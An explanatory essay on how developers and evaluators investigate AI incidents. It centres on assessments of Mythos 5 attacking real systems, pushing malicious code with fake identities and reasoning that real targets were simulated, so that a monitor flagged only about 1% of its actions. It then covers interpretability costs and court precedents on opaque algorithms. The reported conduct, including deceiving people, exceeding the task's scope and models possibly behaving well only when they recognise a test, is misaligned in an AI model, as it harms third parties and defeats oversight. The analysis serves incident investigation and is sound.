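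The reruns supported this. Adding a record that showed the company was a long-established business barely changed how often the model acted against it, from 69% of reruns to 67%. Adding a notice to the site that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in most of those reruns the model only read pages or data. A direct prohibition in a user message cut the rate to zero.

An NLA might have shown "real company" and "authorised" in the activations, but the model had already written both in its reasoning. The researchers learned which of them mattered by changing the evidence for each. The model could have had some other motive that it didn't write down, but a hypothesis based on its written reasoning correctly predicted that the two kinds of evidence would have different effects.

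Anthropic has published only a preliminary assessment of the early version of Opus 4.6. The model never called the environment a simulation in its reasoning, and 87% of its reasoning passages described the attacked systems as related to the exercise. It had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from doing so. It tried to give up seven more times. The transcript again shows a plausible cause that better test design could remove.

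### Why the September account differed from July's

On July 30, Anthropic relied on the models' written reasoning and described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. The September assessment instead attributes the behaviour to two forms of misalignment: recklessness and biased reasoning, in which models interpret evidence in ways that justify what they are doing. The assessment still treats the configuration error as the immediate cause, but no longer as an excuse for the models' actions.

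Anthropic credits the change to a more thorough reading of the chains of thought, reruns from edited transcripts, and interpretability. More careful reading was enough to correct part of the July account, because Opus 4.7 had written that its target was real. For Mythos 5, the main evidence came from the fresh copies, the follow-up questions and the reruns. In its summary, Anthropic rates the model's treatment of evidence as highly concerning on behavioural grounds and says that the interpretability evidence "weakly suggests" a mismatch with its internal state. Without the white-box results, the finding of biased reasoning and recklessness would stand, but the suggestion that Mythos 5 had unstated doubts would lose most of its direct support. Its changing answers would still give some reason to suspect such doubts.

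In September the researchers still trusted written reasoning and follow-up answers the most, because people have more experience interpreting them. They considered reruns and interpretability more sensitive to technical choices and more open to interpretation. They also acknowledged that written reasoning and answers are reliable only if the model has accurate information about why it acted and reports it honestly.

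This ranking is hard to accept without qualification, because relying on the models' statements had produced the July mistake. The same statements also misled an automated monitor, which would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When the researchers gave the monitor only the actions, it flagged about 50%. Experience in reading text helps an investigator understand what a model wrote, but does not show whether the text was sincere.

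The researchers apply a more useful standard when they discuss the language models that graded most of their data. They have the most confidence in results that compare grades between conditions, because an error that affects both conditions equally tends to cancel out. By that standard, the reruns are the strongest evidence in the assessment and the uncontrolled NLA rates are among the weakest. Interpretability results could rank higher if investigators routinely reported controls.

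Investigators may soon have more reason to use white-box analysis. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team now gives investigations of misaligned behaviour as one reason for its work. If models write out less of their reasoning, investigators will have fewer hypotheses from the text to test, so even a method that only suggests hypotheses will be more useful.

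### Looking for a cause in training

Anthropic also looked for the source of the biased reasoning but could not identify a single cause. It found milder examples in training records, such as a model arguing that breaking a rule was acceptable because the tests would not check for it. A grader flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% late in training. The rate should have risen if training had directly rewarded the habit.

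Many training tasks take place in simulated websites and applications. In some faulty tasks that had no solution, Mythos 5 guessed passwords or made up data and wrote that this was acceptable in a simulation. Those tasks were in fact simulated. The researchers suggest that such training may make models more likely to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, but they have not shown that it caused the incident.

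The researchers have better evidence that one decision made the problem worse. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained partly on early versions of tasks that reward a model for accepting that it has hit a legitimate obstacle. The other was trained without these tasks and penalised for asking users unnecessary questions. Employees found the second more usable, and Anthropic released it. In a later experiment, the researchers continued training a partly trained version on a broader set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1.

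Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment. The later experiment used more of these tasks than the company had removed, so it doesn't measure the exact effect of that decision. It is also evidence about a general tendency, so it doesn't show that the discarded version would have behaved better in this run. The researchers reached this explanation by comparing trained models, and their account does not rely on activations.

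### Two assessments of the UK AISI incident

In July 2026 Mythos 5 also acted against real people during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. The internet connection was deliberate this time, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

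UK AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse safeguards, and some runs had faulty instructions that seemed to rule out any permitted solution. These don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted this way when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. In August, AISI wrote that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

AISI and Anthropic published separate assessments on October 23. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) presents AISI's assessment. AISI had full access to the models' chains of thought, and its main findings come from text and reruns, not activations. It took the transcript just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and edited the context summary to say, in up to 16 different ways, that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the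 test or that the internet was real. AISI then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it about the situation.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every rerun. The researchers then added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 reruns (12%, approximate 95% interval 4–30%). In September, Anthropic had found the same gap between words and actions in a different incident, using a different kind of edit.

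The two results differ in that a single clear statement that a host was real ended the original attack in Anthropic's experiment, while 16 statements in AISI's did not. The position of the evidence may explain this difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool output, whereas AISI's edits were in a long summary that also contained contrary statements. Anthropic's reminders similarly lost much of their effect within three turns. The model in AISI's experiment was also further along, having already prepared the code.

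Järviniemi and colleagues describe the pattern as "motivated reasoning", which is close to what Anthropic calls biased reasoning. They listed 15 types of argument they judged clearly invalid and counted how often models used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. One was that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, but human developers who use such assistants have these files too. Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

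The researchers also point out that every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the maintainer was real, so good arguments were available for the right conclusion and bad ones were less necessary. A matching test with a simulated maintainer would show whether Mythos 5 also makes invalid arguments that a fictional person is real, particularly when that conclusion would let it finish its task.

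Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine of AISI's 43 Mythos 5 runs in which the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic developed the model and has access to its internals, and Lindsey lists this assessment among the investigations Anthropic's interpretability team has contributed to. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic considered the main case about as serious as the malicious package incident, but judged that the model had departed somewhat less from its task because it had tried permitted methods first. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". That judgment is based on what the model told other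 people, which the transcript records, so it doesn't require evidence of what the model believed.

Both organisations found that Mythos 5 behaved more aggressively than the other models they compared, and that newer Claude models were much less aggressive. To reach its main conclusions, AISI therefore needed the transcripts, the full reasoning and the ability to rerun the model, but not the model's activations. However, the two assessments are not fully independent, because the organisations shared transcripts and discussed their findings throughout.

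### Why newer models behaved better

Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason for the improvement. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that newer models held back because they recognised they were being tested.

Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also recorded the main reason the models wrote for not going through with an attack.

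| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main written reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
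| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low rate doesn't necessarily indicate restraint. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so it might try if the task were easier. The written reasons are only the models' own accounts, and the researchers describe these results as indicative.

Test recognition can distort the rates in either direction. A model that treats its targets as simulated may attack more freely, and 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs included a statement that its tool results were fabricated. A model that treats the task as an alignment test may behave unusually well. The possibility of such a test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in the newer Claude models' runs. The newer models' better results could therefore come from better values, better detection of tests, or both.

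In Anthropic's simulated version of the challenge, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. The experiment with additional alignment tasks also used simulated scenarios. A model that had become better at recognising tests could have scored well in both, so Anthropic's September evidence does not settle whether good results reflect better alignment.

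White-box evidence could be more useful in this dispute than it was in explaining Mythos 5's attacks. A model might recognise a test without writing so, as the NLA readings of Opus 4.6 suggested, and reading its reasoning would then underestimate how often it recognises tests. Investigators could compare readings of test recognition in Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 on the same scenarios, using ordinary coding sessions as a control. They could then suppress the test-recognition features in Mythos 5.1. If this raised its attack rate and suppressing unrelated features did not, the result would support AISI's explanation. If the rate stayed low, better training would become a more likely explanation, unless the model still recognised the test in a way the intervention had missed.

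METR has agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, and AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate review. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some in which the model had internet access. It found these, including the Opus 4.6 incident, while assembling records for METR's investigation. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. An outside reviewer could also ask for the missing controls, starting with NLA readings of Mythos 5 in a test that really was simulated.

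## Cost, staff and access

Anthropic could have run the missing NLA control on a genuine simulation with little extra computing, but someone would have had to design it and check the results. White-box work also requires tools built for each model version, computing for each case, and expert time to read and test the findings.

No developer appears to have published the total cost of a white-box investigation, and published figures cover only parts of the work. Reading one attribution graph took a few hours in 2025. Karvonen and colleagues' automated investigator, which only edits prompts and reruns the model, costs $1–2 per investigation. METR's review of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in API credits just to read text, or roughly $300 for each of its 1,300 transcripts.

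### Building tools for each model version

Transcoders, NLAs and probes fit one set of weights, so a developer that updates its model has to retrain them or at least recheck them. The cross-layer transcoder is probably the most expensive to train. Each of its features has one list of weights for reading the residual stream and another for every layer it writes to. With L layers, F features per layer and d numbers per activation, the total is

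weights = F × d × (L + L(L + 1)/2).

If the pharmacy's model has the dimensions of Qwen 2.5 7B (28 layers, with 3,584 numbers per token at each layer) and its transcoder has 100,000 features per layer, the transcoder has about 156 billion weights, more than 20 times as many as the model.

Training takes about six operations per weight per token. For a billion tokens, that is

6 × 156 billion × 1 billion ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁰ operations.

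A GPU that sustains 200 trillion operations a second would need about 1,300 hours, or $3,900 at an assumed $3 an hour. Software that skips inactive features could reduce the time and cost considerably. Separate transcoders for each layer would have about an eighth as many weights, but their graphs tend to contain more repeated features.

The cost rises faster than the size of the model. One training run for a model with 10 times the weights would cost about $68,000, or 17 times as much. This assumes the dimensions of Llama 2 70B (80 layers, with 8,192 numbers per token at each layer) and the same number of features per layer.

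An NLA requires training two copies of the model. A probe needs almost no computing, but someone has to collect good examples, including medicines for which 5 mL is the right dose.

### A budget for the pharmacy incident

The budget below assumes that an expert hour costs $150, that the team trains the transcoder five times to find good settings, and that the team reads 10 graphs at three hours each. The hours for other tasks are rough guesses.

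| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder training | 6,500 GPU hours | $19,500 |
| NLA training | 2,000 GPU hours | $6,000 |
| Building and checking the tools | 440 expert hours | $66,000 |
| **Tools, once per model version** | | **$91,500** |
| Records and surrounding system | 16 expert hours | $2,400 |
| Reruns and edits | 8 expert hours | $1,200 |
| Reading graphs | 30 expert hours | $4,500 |
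| NLA and probe readings | 10 expert hours | $1,500 |
| Validation | 40 expert hours | $6,000 |
| Report | 16 expert hours | $2,400 |
| Computing for the case | | $100 |
| **Each case** | | **$18,100** |

If the tools are used only for this incident, the total cost is $109,600, and 60% of that goes to building and checking them. Computing for the case adds very little. For example, suppressing 100 features, one at a time, in 20 prompts at three strengths would take 6,000 forward passes. At 2,000 tokens each, that is about 14 minutes of GPU time.

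Longer texts cost more to read with an NLA because the verbalizer writes a separate description for each token. Anthropic's researchers took five sets of readings of 2,430 answers from Mythos 5. If the answers averaged 100 tokens and the descriptions averaged 150, the verbalizer wrote about 182 million tokens. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, that would cost about $1,800, the same as 12 hours of an expert's time in this budget.

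Sharing the tools among n cases brings the cost of each to

$91,500 / n + $18,100.

The cost per case is $36,400 with five cases, $27,250 with 10 and about $19,000 with 100. Beyond about five cases, the work on each case costs more than its share of the tools. With 12 or more, validation becomes the largest item. But a developer that replaces its model every few months may never have five cases on one version. With two serious incidents per version, each case would cost $63,850.

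For a model the size of Llama 2 70B, five transcoder runs would cost $340,000, and computing would overtake staff as the main expense. An investigation that stopped after the records and reruns would still cost about $6,000, including the report.

### Why tracing cannot be routine

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, first scanning them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million (1.9%). Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, which involved seven runs in total.

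If experts had spent three hours tracing one token in each of the 9.2 million, the work would have taken 27.6 million hours. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 full-time staff work on pragmatic interpretability, which applies interpretability methods to present safety problems. Sixty people each working 1,800 hours a year would need more than 250 years. Other researchers could help, but no plausible amount of hiring would provide enough staff.

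Probes are much better suited to routine use than graphs. Scoring a token with a simple probe takes about 7,000 operations, compared with about 14 billion for the pharmacy's model to process that token. A developer could therefore run probes on every conversation while the activations are still in memory and build graphs for only a handful of cases.

People still have to judge what an automated system flags. Anthropic reported that in spring 2026 its automated review of training environments was finding problems faster than staff could fix them or filter them out. In some cases, reviewers dismissed flags as false positives and left flawed environments in training longer than they should have.

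### Which incidents justify white-box work

Examining the model's internals makes sense when logs and reruns leave at least two explanations that would lead to different decisions. The incident should also be severe, likely to recur, or unclear as to whether the model made a mistake or acted intentionally.

The infant's overdose was severe, but that alone doesn't justify tracing, because the chain should add a range check whatever happened inside the model. Tracing would be easier to justify if reruns with the leaflet changed to 0.4 mL gave a mixture of "4 mL" and "5 mL" and the chain still couldn't tell which other labels to recall.

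Logs were enough to identify the outdated instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts, and Anthropic could explain the Opus 4.7 incident from text and reruns. Mythos 5 was a better candidate for white-box analysis because what it wrote about its environment conflicted with how it acted. Anthropic also had to choose between cases, and it has studied the Opus 4.6 incident in less depth, partly because it discovered it later and partly because the incident involved an early version of an older model, trained on a significantly different mix of tasks.

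In the pharmacy budget, the white-box work adds roughly $21,000 to a $6,000 investigation if 10 cases share the tools. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they traced, and at that rate each useful explanation would cost about $85,000. That is more than a single shop would pay, though a national chain deciding whether to recheck every liquid medicine might pay it.

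*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025), which sets out the approach of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends a similar order for research. It advises researchers to begin with simple methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the chain of thought, and to add complexity only when these fail. It also counts steering (changing a model's activations to alter its behaviour) as simple, so the order depends on how much effort a method takes rather than on whether it uses text or internals.

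Developers should also examine a small random sample of the incidents they consider settled, because some may not be. In July, Anthropic accepted the models' written statements that they were in a simulation, and a strict triage rule might have closed the case there. Examining a sample would catch some mistakes of this kind and show how often an NLA produces an alarming description when nothing unusual has happened.

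### Who can do the work

The developer has the weights, the tools and the people who built them. A company that runs an open-weight model also has the weights and can use *circuit-tracer*, the free library that Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced. The library computes a graph for any supported model that already has transcoders. If the pharmacy chain ran such a model, it could skip the largest item in the budget.

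The hardware can be modest. According to the instructions for *circuit-tracer*, Google's Gemma 2 2B works on the 15 GB GPUs in Colab, Google's service for running code online. Neuronpedia's website doesn't let users suppress a feature and observe the result, so they have to write code for that. A chain without a programmer could therefore get a diagram of the overdose but not test it.

An outside investigator depends on the access the developer grants. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, with 10 business days of API access and the model's reasoning visible. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. With this kind of access, investigators can question a model and probably rerun it, but they cannot read its activations.

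METR's terms for the four cybersecurity incidents are more generous. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can agree to extend it. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and can talk to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. Anthropic does not say in its summary of the terms whether METR can use the weights or the interpretability tools.

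The 440 hours of tool-building in the pharmacy budget would take one engineer 11 weeks, and Mythos 5 is presumably much larger than the pharmacy's model, so in eight weeks METR would probably have to use Anthropic's own NLAs. It could test how well they work, but it would still be relying on tools built by the company under investigation.

### When a developer explains its own model

A developer has an interest in the result of its own investigation. Misalignment may lead customers and regulators to ask whether the model should be on sale, whereas an operational failure calls for a better configuration. This interest can affect the result of white-box analysis because the developer's staff choose the tokens, layers, thresholds and controls, and few outsiders can repeat the work.

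Anthropic's conduct after the July incidents is some evidence of good faith. It withdrew its milder explanation in favour of one worse for the company, and it published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on the analysis. Readers can use the transcript to check how Anthropic interpreted the model's reasoning, but they can't use it to check the NLA readings.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's own researchers can't meet that standard. The company announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic had earlier signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

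EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. In the same article, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, argues that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

Redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that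 evidence is missing but can't weigh it. An account of a model's internals could be redacted for the same reason if it revealed how the developer had built or trained the model.

An unpaid evaluator can still become dependent on the developer that gives it access. METR worked on the Mythos 5.1 evaluation without pay, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. An evaluator that wants access again may also be reluctant to criticise the developer, although METR's open account of the redactions suggests that it can resist that pressure.

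An outsider could reduce the conflict of interest without having the weights. In the pharmacy case, the chain's expert could choose the control questions, the layer and the predicted change in the gap between "5" and "0", and give them to the developer in writing. The developer's staff would then run the tests while the expert watched, and give the expert all the results. This would take a few days of the expert's time. It would not protect against a developer that falsified the results or tested a different model, so the expert would also need one of the methods for checking which model had run.

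### How two laboratories changed their priorities

The statement by Nanda and colleagues followed a year in which Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to direct work on problems it considers critical to making advanced AI go well. The team now measures progress with tasks that give clear feedback. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the same change, Nanda says interpretability researchers can contribute by investigating in depth what models are doing and by working directly with internals, for example by steering a model so that it doesn't register that it is being tested.

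Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts, but now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a growing need for forensic investigation, root-cause analysis and clear public explanations of misaligned behaviour. Another is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

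These changes should put more skilled people on incidents, but they could slow the basic research that produced attribution graphs. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability methods need extra resources and must still compete with less demanding methods that use only a model's text and behaviour. On this view, the methods that survive are those that score well on the chosen task, even if others would have produced more understanding. The post argues that NLAs fall short because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and because the verbalizer can report thoughts the model did not have.

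The objection is partly right for incident work, where the task is to understand what happened and a good score is only a substitute for that understanding. However, a full account of a model's mechanisms is of little use to an investigator who needs an answer within weeks. NLAs also helped Anthropic find the mismatched training examples behind Claude's unexpected use of Russian.

### Automated investigators

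AI systems could take over many of the expert hours. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce 10 known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The researchers gave 28 experienced people up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods did better than the people's, and starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

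The agents could check their progress against public benchmarks. An investigator has no benchmark for the true cause of an overdose, but can measure whether an explanation predicts the effects of new interventions. An agent could propose explanations and run hundreds of these tests overnight, as long as someone else held back a final set of tests so that the agent couldn't fit its explanation to them.

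*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* automates the interpretation of attribution graphs. Its evidence comes from short factual prompts given to Gemma 2 2B, and the method does not yet model how attention moves information between positions. This is a serious gap for the pharmacy case, because the model may have copied the "5" from the leaflet and lost the "0".

In the pharmacy budget, cutting the time spent reading graphs and activations from 40 hours to four would save $5,400 per case. Cutting tool-building from 440 hours to 110 would save $49,500 per model version, so a developer with few incidents would save the most by automating the construction of transcoders and NLAs.

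People would still have to check the results. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Similarly, Anthropic's incident researchers designed the automated graders and read the outputs the graders flagged, but could not check every grade by hand.

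## Precedents from earlier automated decisions

Long before language models were widely used, people asked how machines had reached decisions about them. The company behind the system usually held most of the evidence, as the developer would in the pharmacy case. Courts and investigators therefore had to decide how much of the system the affected people could see, and whether anyone needed to look inside it.

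### A secret score at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses criminal records and an interview to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. Loomis scored as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the scores.

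Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), he argued that he could not check the scores because Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, keeps the weighting of the factors secret. He also objected that the scores describe groups of offenders rather than individuals, and that they take gender into account.

The court upheld the sentence. It noted that the COMPAS report listed 21 questions with Loomis's answers, such as 12 previous arrests. He could therefore check the answers and argue that other information showed the scores were wrong.

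That kind of check can catch a wrong input but not a wrong weight. Loomis contended that COMPAS treated gender as a factor in criminal behaviour, while the state said that it only compared men with other men. Someone with access to the formula could have settled the dispute. The pharmacy's error is easier to challenge because anyone can compare the label with the leaflet, but nobody can look up Loomis's true risk of reoffending.

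The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and it required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that include the scores must carry five warnings, including that the company has kept its method secret.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on the sentencing judge's statement that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. Nobody can test that statement, because the judge can't decide the case again without having seen the COMPAS score. If a language model made the same claim about its own decision, investigators could remove the score from its input, run it again, and see whether the decision changed.

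Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. The court had also refused a brief from Northpointe, over her objection.

### A score that teachers could not reproduce

The following year, a federal judge in Texas took a stricter view of secrecy. Houston's school district had been rating teachers with EVAAS, a program owned by the software company SAS. EVAAS estimates how much a teacher's students improved in standardised tests compared with the state average. The rating depended on the size of this estimate relative to its uncertainty:

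index = estimated effect / standard error.

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five bands. A teacher with an estimate of −4.00 and a standard error of 2.00 would have an index of exactly −2 and fall in the second-lowest band. With the same standard error, an estimate of −4.02 would put the teacher in the lowest band.

The Houston Independent School District aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Nine teachers and their union sued to stop it from using scores from the software company SAS to end teachers' contracts. Education Week (2017) reported that neither the teachers nor the district could see how SAS calculated the scores. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas's ruling in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the district did not audit the scores and conceded that teachers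 could not reproduce their own. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would get.

Mistakes were also hard to correct. The district told teachers that changing one person's information would require paying to reanalyze the whole district, which could change everyone else's score. The judge concluded that no teacher could verify a score without the data behind every other teacher's score.

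The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. An appeal court had ruled that this denied them a fair process, even though they had been able to question the laboratory's director. A similar problem would arise if the pharmacy's provider explained in general how it tests its models but had deleted the weights or the exact text from the incident.

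The judge let the teachers pursue their claim that they had no fair way to check whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the scores measured good teaching. The judge reasoned that the US Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools as long as the tools have some rational connection to a legitimate aim.

The teachers did not get the formula. The judge wrote that if a public body's use of a secret algorithm is incompatible with a fair process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact. The two sides then settled before any final ruling. According to the AFT, the teachers' national union, the district agreed to restrict its use of such scores and pay $237,000 towards legal costs.

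The two courts differed partly because the scores carried different weight. The Wisconsin court found that the sentencing judge had given COMPAS little or no weight, while Houston had made low scores a reason for not renewing contracts. In the pharmacy, two people let the label through, so the developer could argue that its model did not make the decision. That argument would be weaker if staff routinely accepted the assistant's answers without checking them.

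### Reading the code or testing the program

Some criminal defendants have asked for the program itself. Probabilistic genotyping software analyses DNA samples that contain traces from several people, which laboratories often can't interpret by hand. It calculates a likelihood ratio (LR):

LR = P(DNA data if the suspect contributed) / P(DNA data if an unrelated person did instead).

As with a signal in a model's activations, the ratio shows how far the evidence should shift someone's earlier estimate.

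In New Jersey, prosecutors used a program called TrueAllele to link Corey Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask after a fatal shooting. Pickett asked for the program's source code, which is about 170,000 lines long. Mark Perlin, who co-founded the company that makes TrueAllele, estimated that one person would need about eight and a half years to read the code. The company offered to let an expert view it under video surveillance and take only handwritten notes, with an automatic $1 million fine for breaking the terms. Pickett's expert replied that a rigorous inspection would also require running the code.

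In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division ruled that Pickett was entitled to the source code of TrueAllele, the DNA analysis software used in his prosecution. The code was to be provided under a protective order, along with records of tests, bugs and changes. The judges doubted that the existing validation studies could replace an inspection. Only seven of the 36 studies had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Mark Perlin, TrueAllele's creator, was an author of six of those.

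The judges' best example was FST, a program that New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions. It had passed several validation studies, but when outsiders obtained the code, they found an undocumented function that dropped a DNA location from the calculation if certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97. According to the judges, the program had been overestimating the likelihood of guilt. Testers could easily miss a fault like this because it appears only under a condition they don't know about.

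STRmix, a competing program, is a less convincing example. The judges cited coding errors that had affected 60 criminal cases, but they accepted that testing had revealed errors in the program before anyone inspected the code. The developers responded in a correction, STRmix (2021), that some of the information about their software in the case was wrong.

In March 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit decided in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* that evidence from TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program, could be reliable enough for a trial without disclosure of the program's code. Police had found a gun in a bag with Anderson's ID, and TrueAllele calculated a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion for his DNA. The judges emphasised that the defence could test the program. Anderson's lawyers had access to the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, and a computer running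 TrueAllele with the DNA profiles from the case and about 27,000 others.

The rulings are less contradictory than they look. Pickett's case was about what a defendant may see before a hearing on reliability, while Anderson's was about whether the prosecution had shown that the evidence was reliable enough to use. Anderson had also received more material than Pickett had when Pickett appealed.

Testing can measure how often a program goes wrong, which is difficult to estimate from its code. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit cited a study with a false-positive rate of 0.005%, or one in 20,000. If the defence had compared the gun sample with 27,000 profiles of unrelated people and found no false match, the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate for that sample would have been about 3 / 27,000, or 0.011%.

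The government's expert also estimated that, for a ratio as high as Anderson's, the error rate was about one in 146 trillion. No experiment could count errors that rare, so such an estimate must come from a statistical model. A fault in the program could distort both the ratio and the estimate.

Testers can also compare programs. TrueAllele's maker ran five others on Anderson's sample, and the judges described all the results as similar to TrueAllele's. *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, a Forensic Magazine article by the government's expert, lists ratios from 1,710 to 17.2 trillion. All five programs linked Anderson to the gun, and the low ratios aren't necessarily errors, because simpler programs use less of the information in a sample. But the differences could matter a great deal in a case with little other evidence. If the odds were 1 to 10,000 before the DNA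 result, a ratio of 1,710 would raise the probability to only 15%, while 11.5 trillion would make it a near certainty.

Access to code also has little value if nobody inspects it. Paul Caneiro, whom New Jersey prosecutors accused of murdering four members of a family, challenged DNA evidence from the STRmix software. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), the Superior Court judge noted that the defence's computer scientists called a comprehensive review essential, but that none had completed one for the hearing. After twelve days of testimony and argument, the judge allowed the evidence.

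Reading a language model's source code would usually reveal less than reading FST's did. The code that runs the model is mostly generic, and the model's behaviour depends on weights that nobody can read line by line. The software around the model is more like FST. If the pharmacy's retrieval step contained a rule that stripped leading zeros, a programmer might spot it by reading the code, but testers would find it only if they tried doses below 1 mL. Rerunning the model is the equivalent of testing the weights, and an attribution graph partly substitutes for reading them.

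### A fatal crash explained from logs

In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published its report in 2019. Its investigators could see from the car's logs what the sensors had detected, how the software had classified it and what path the software had predicted for it.

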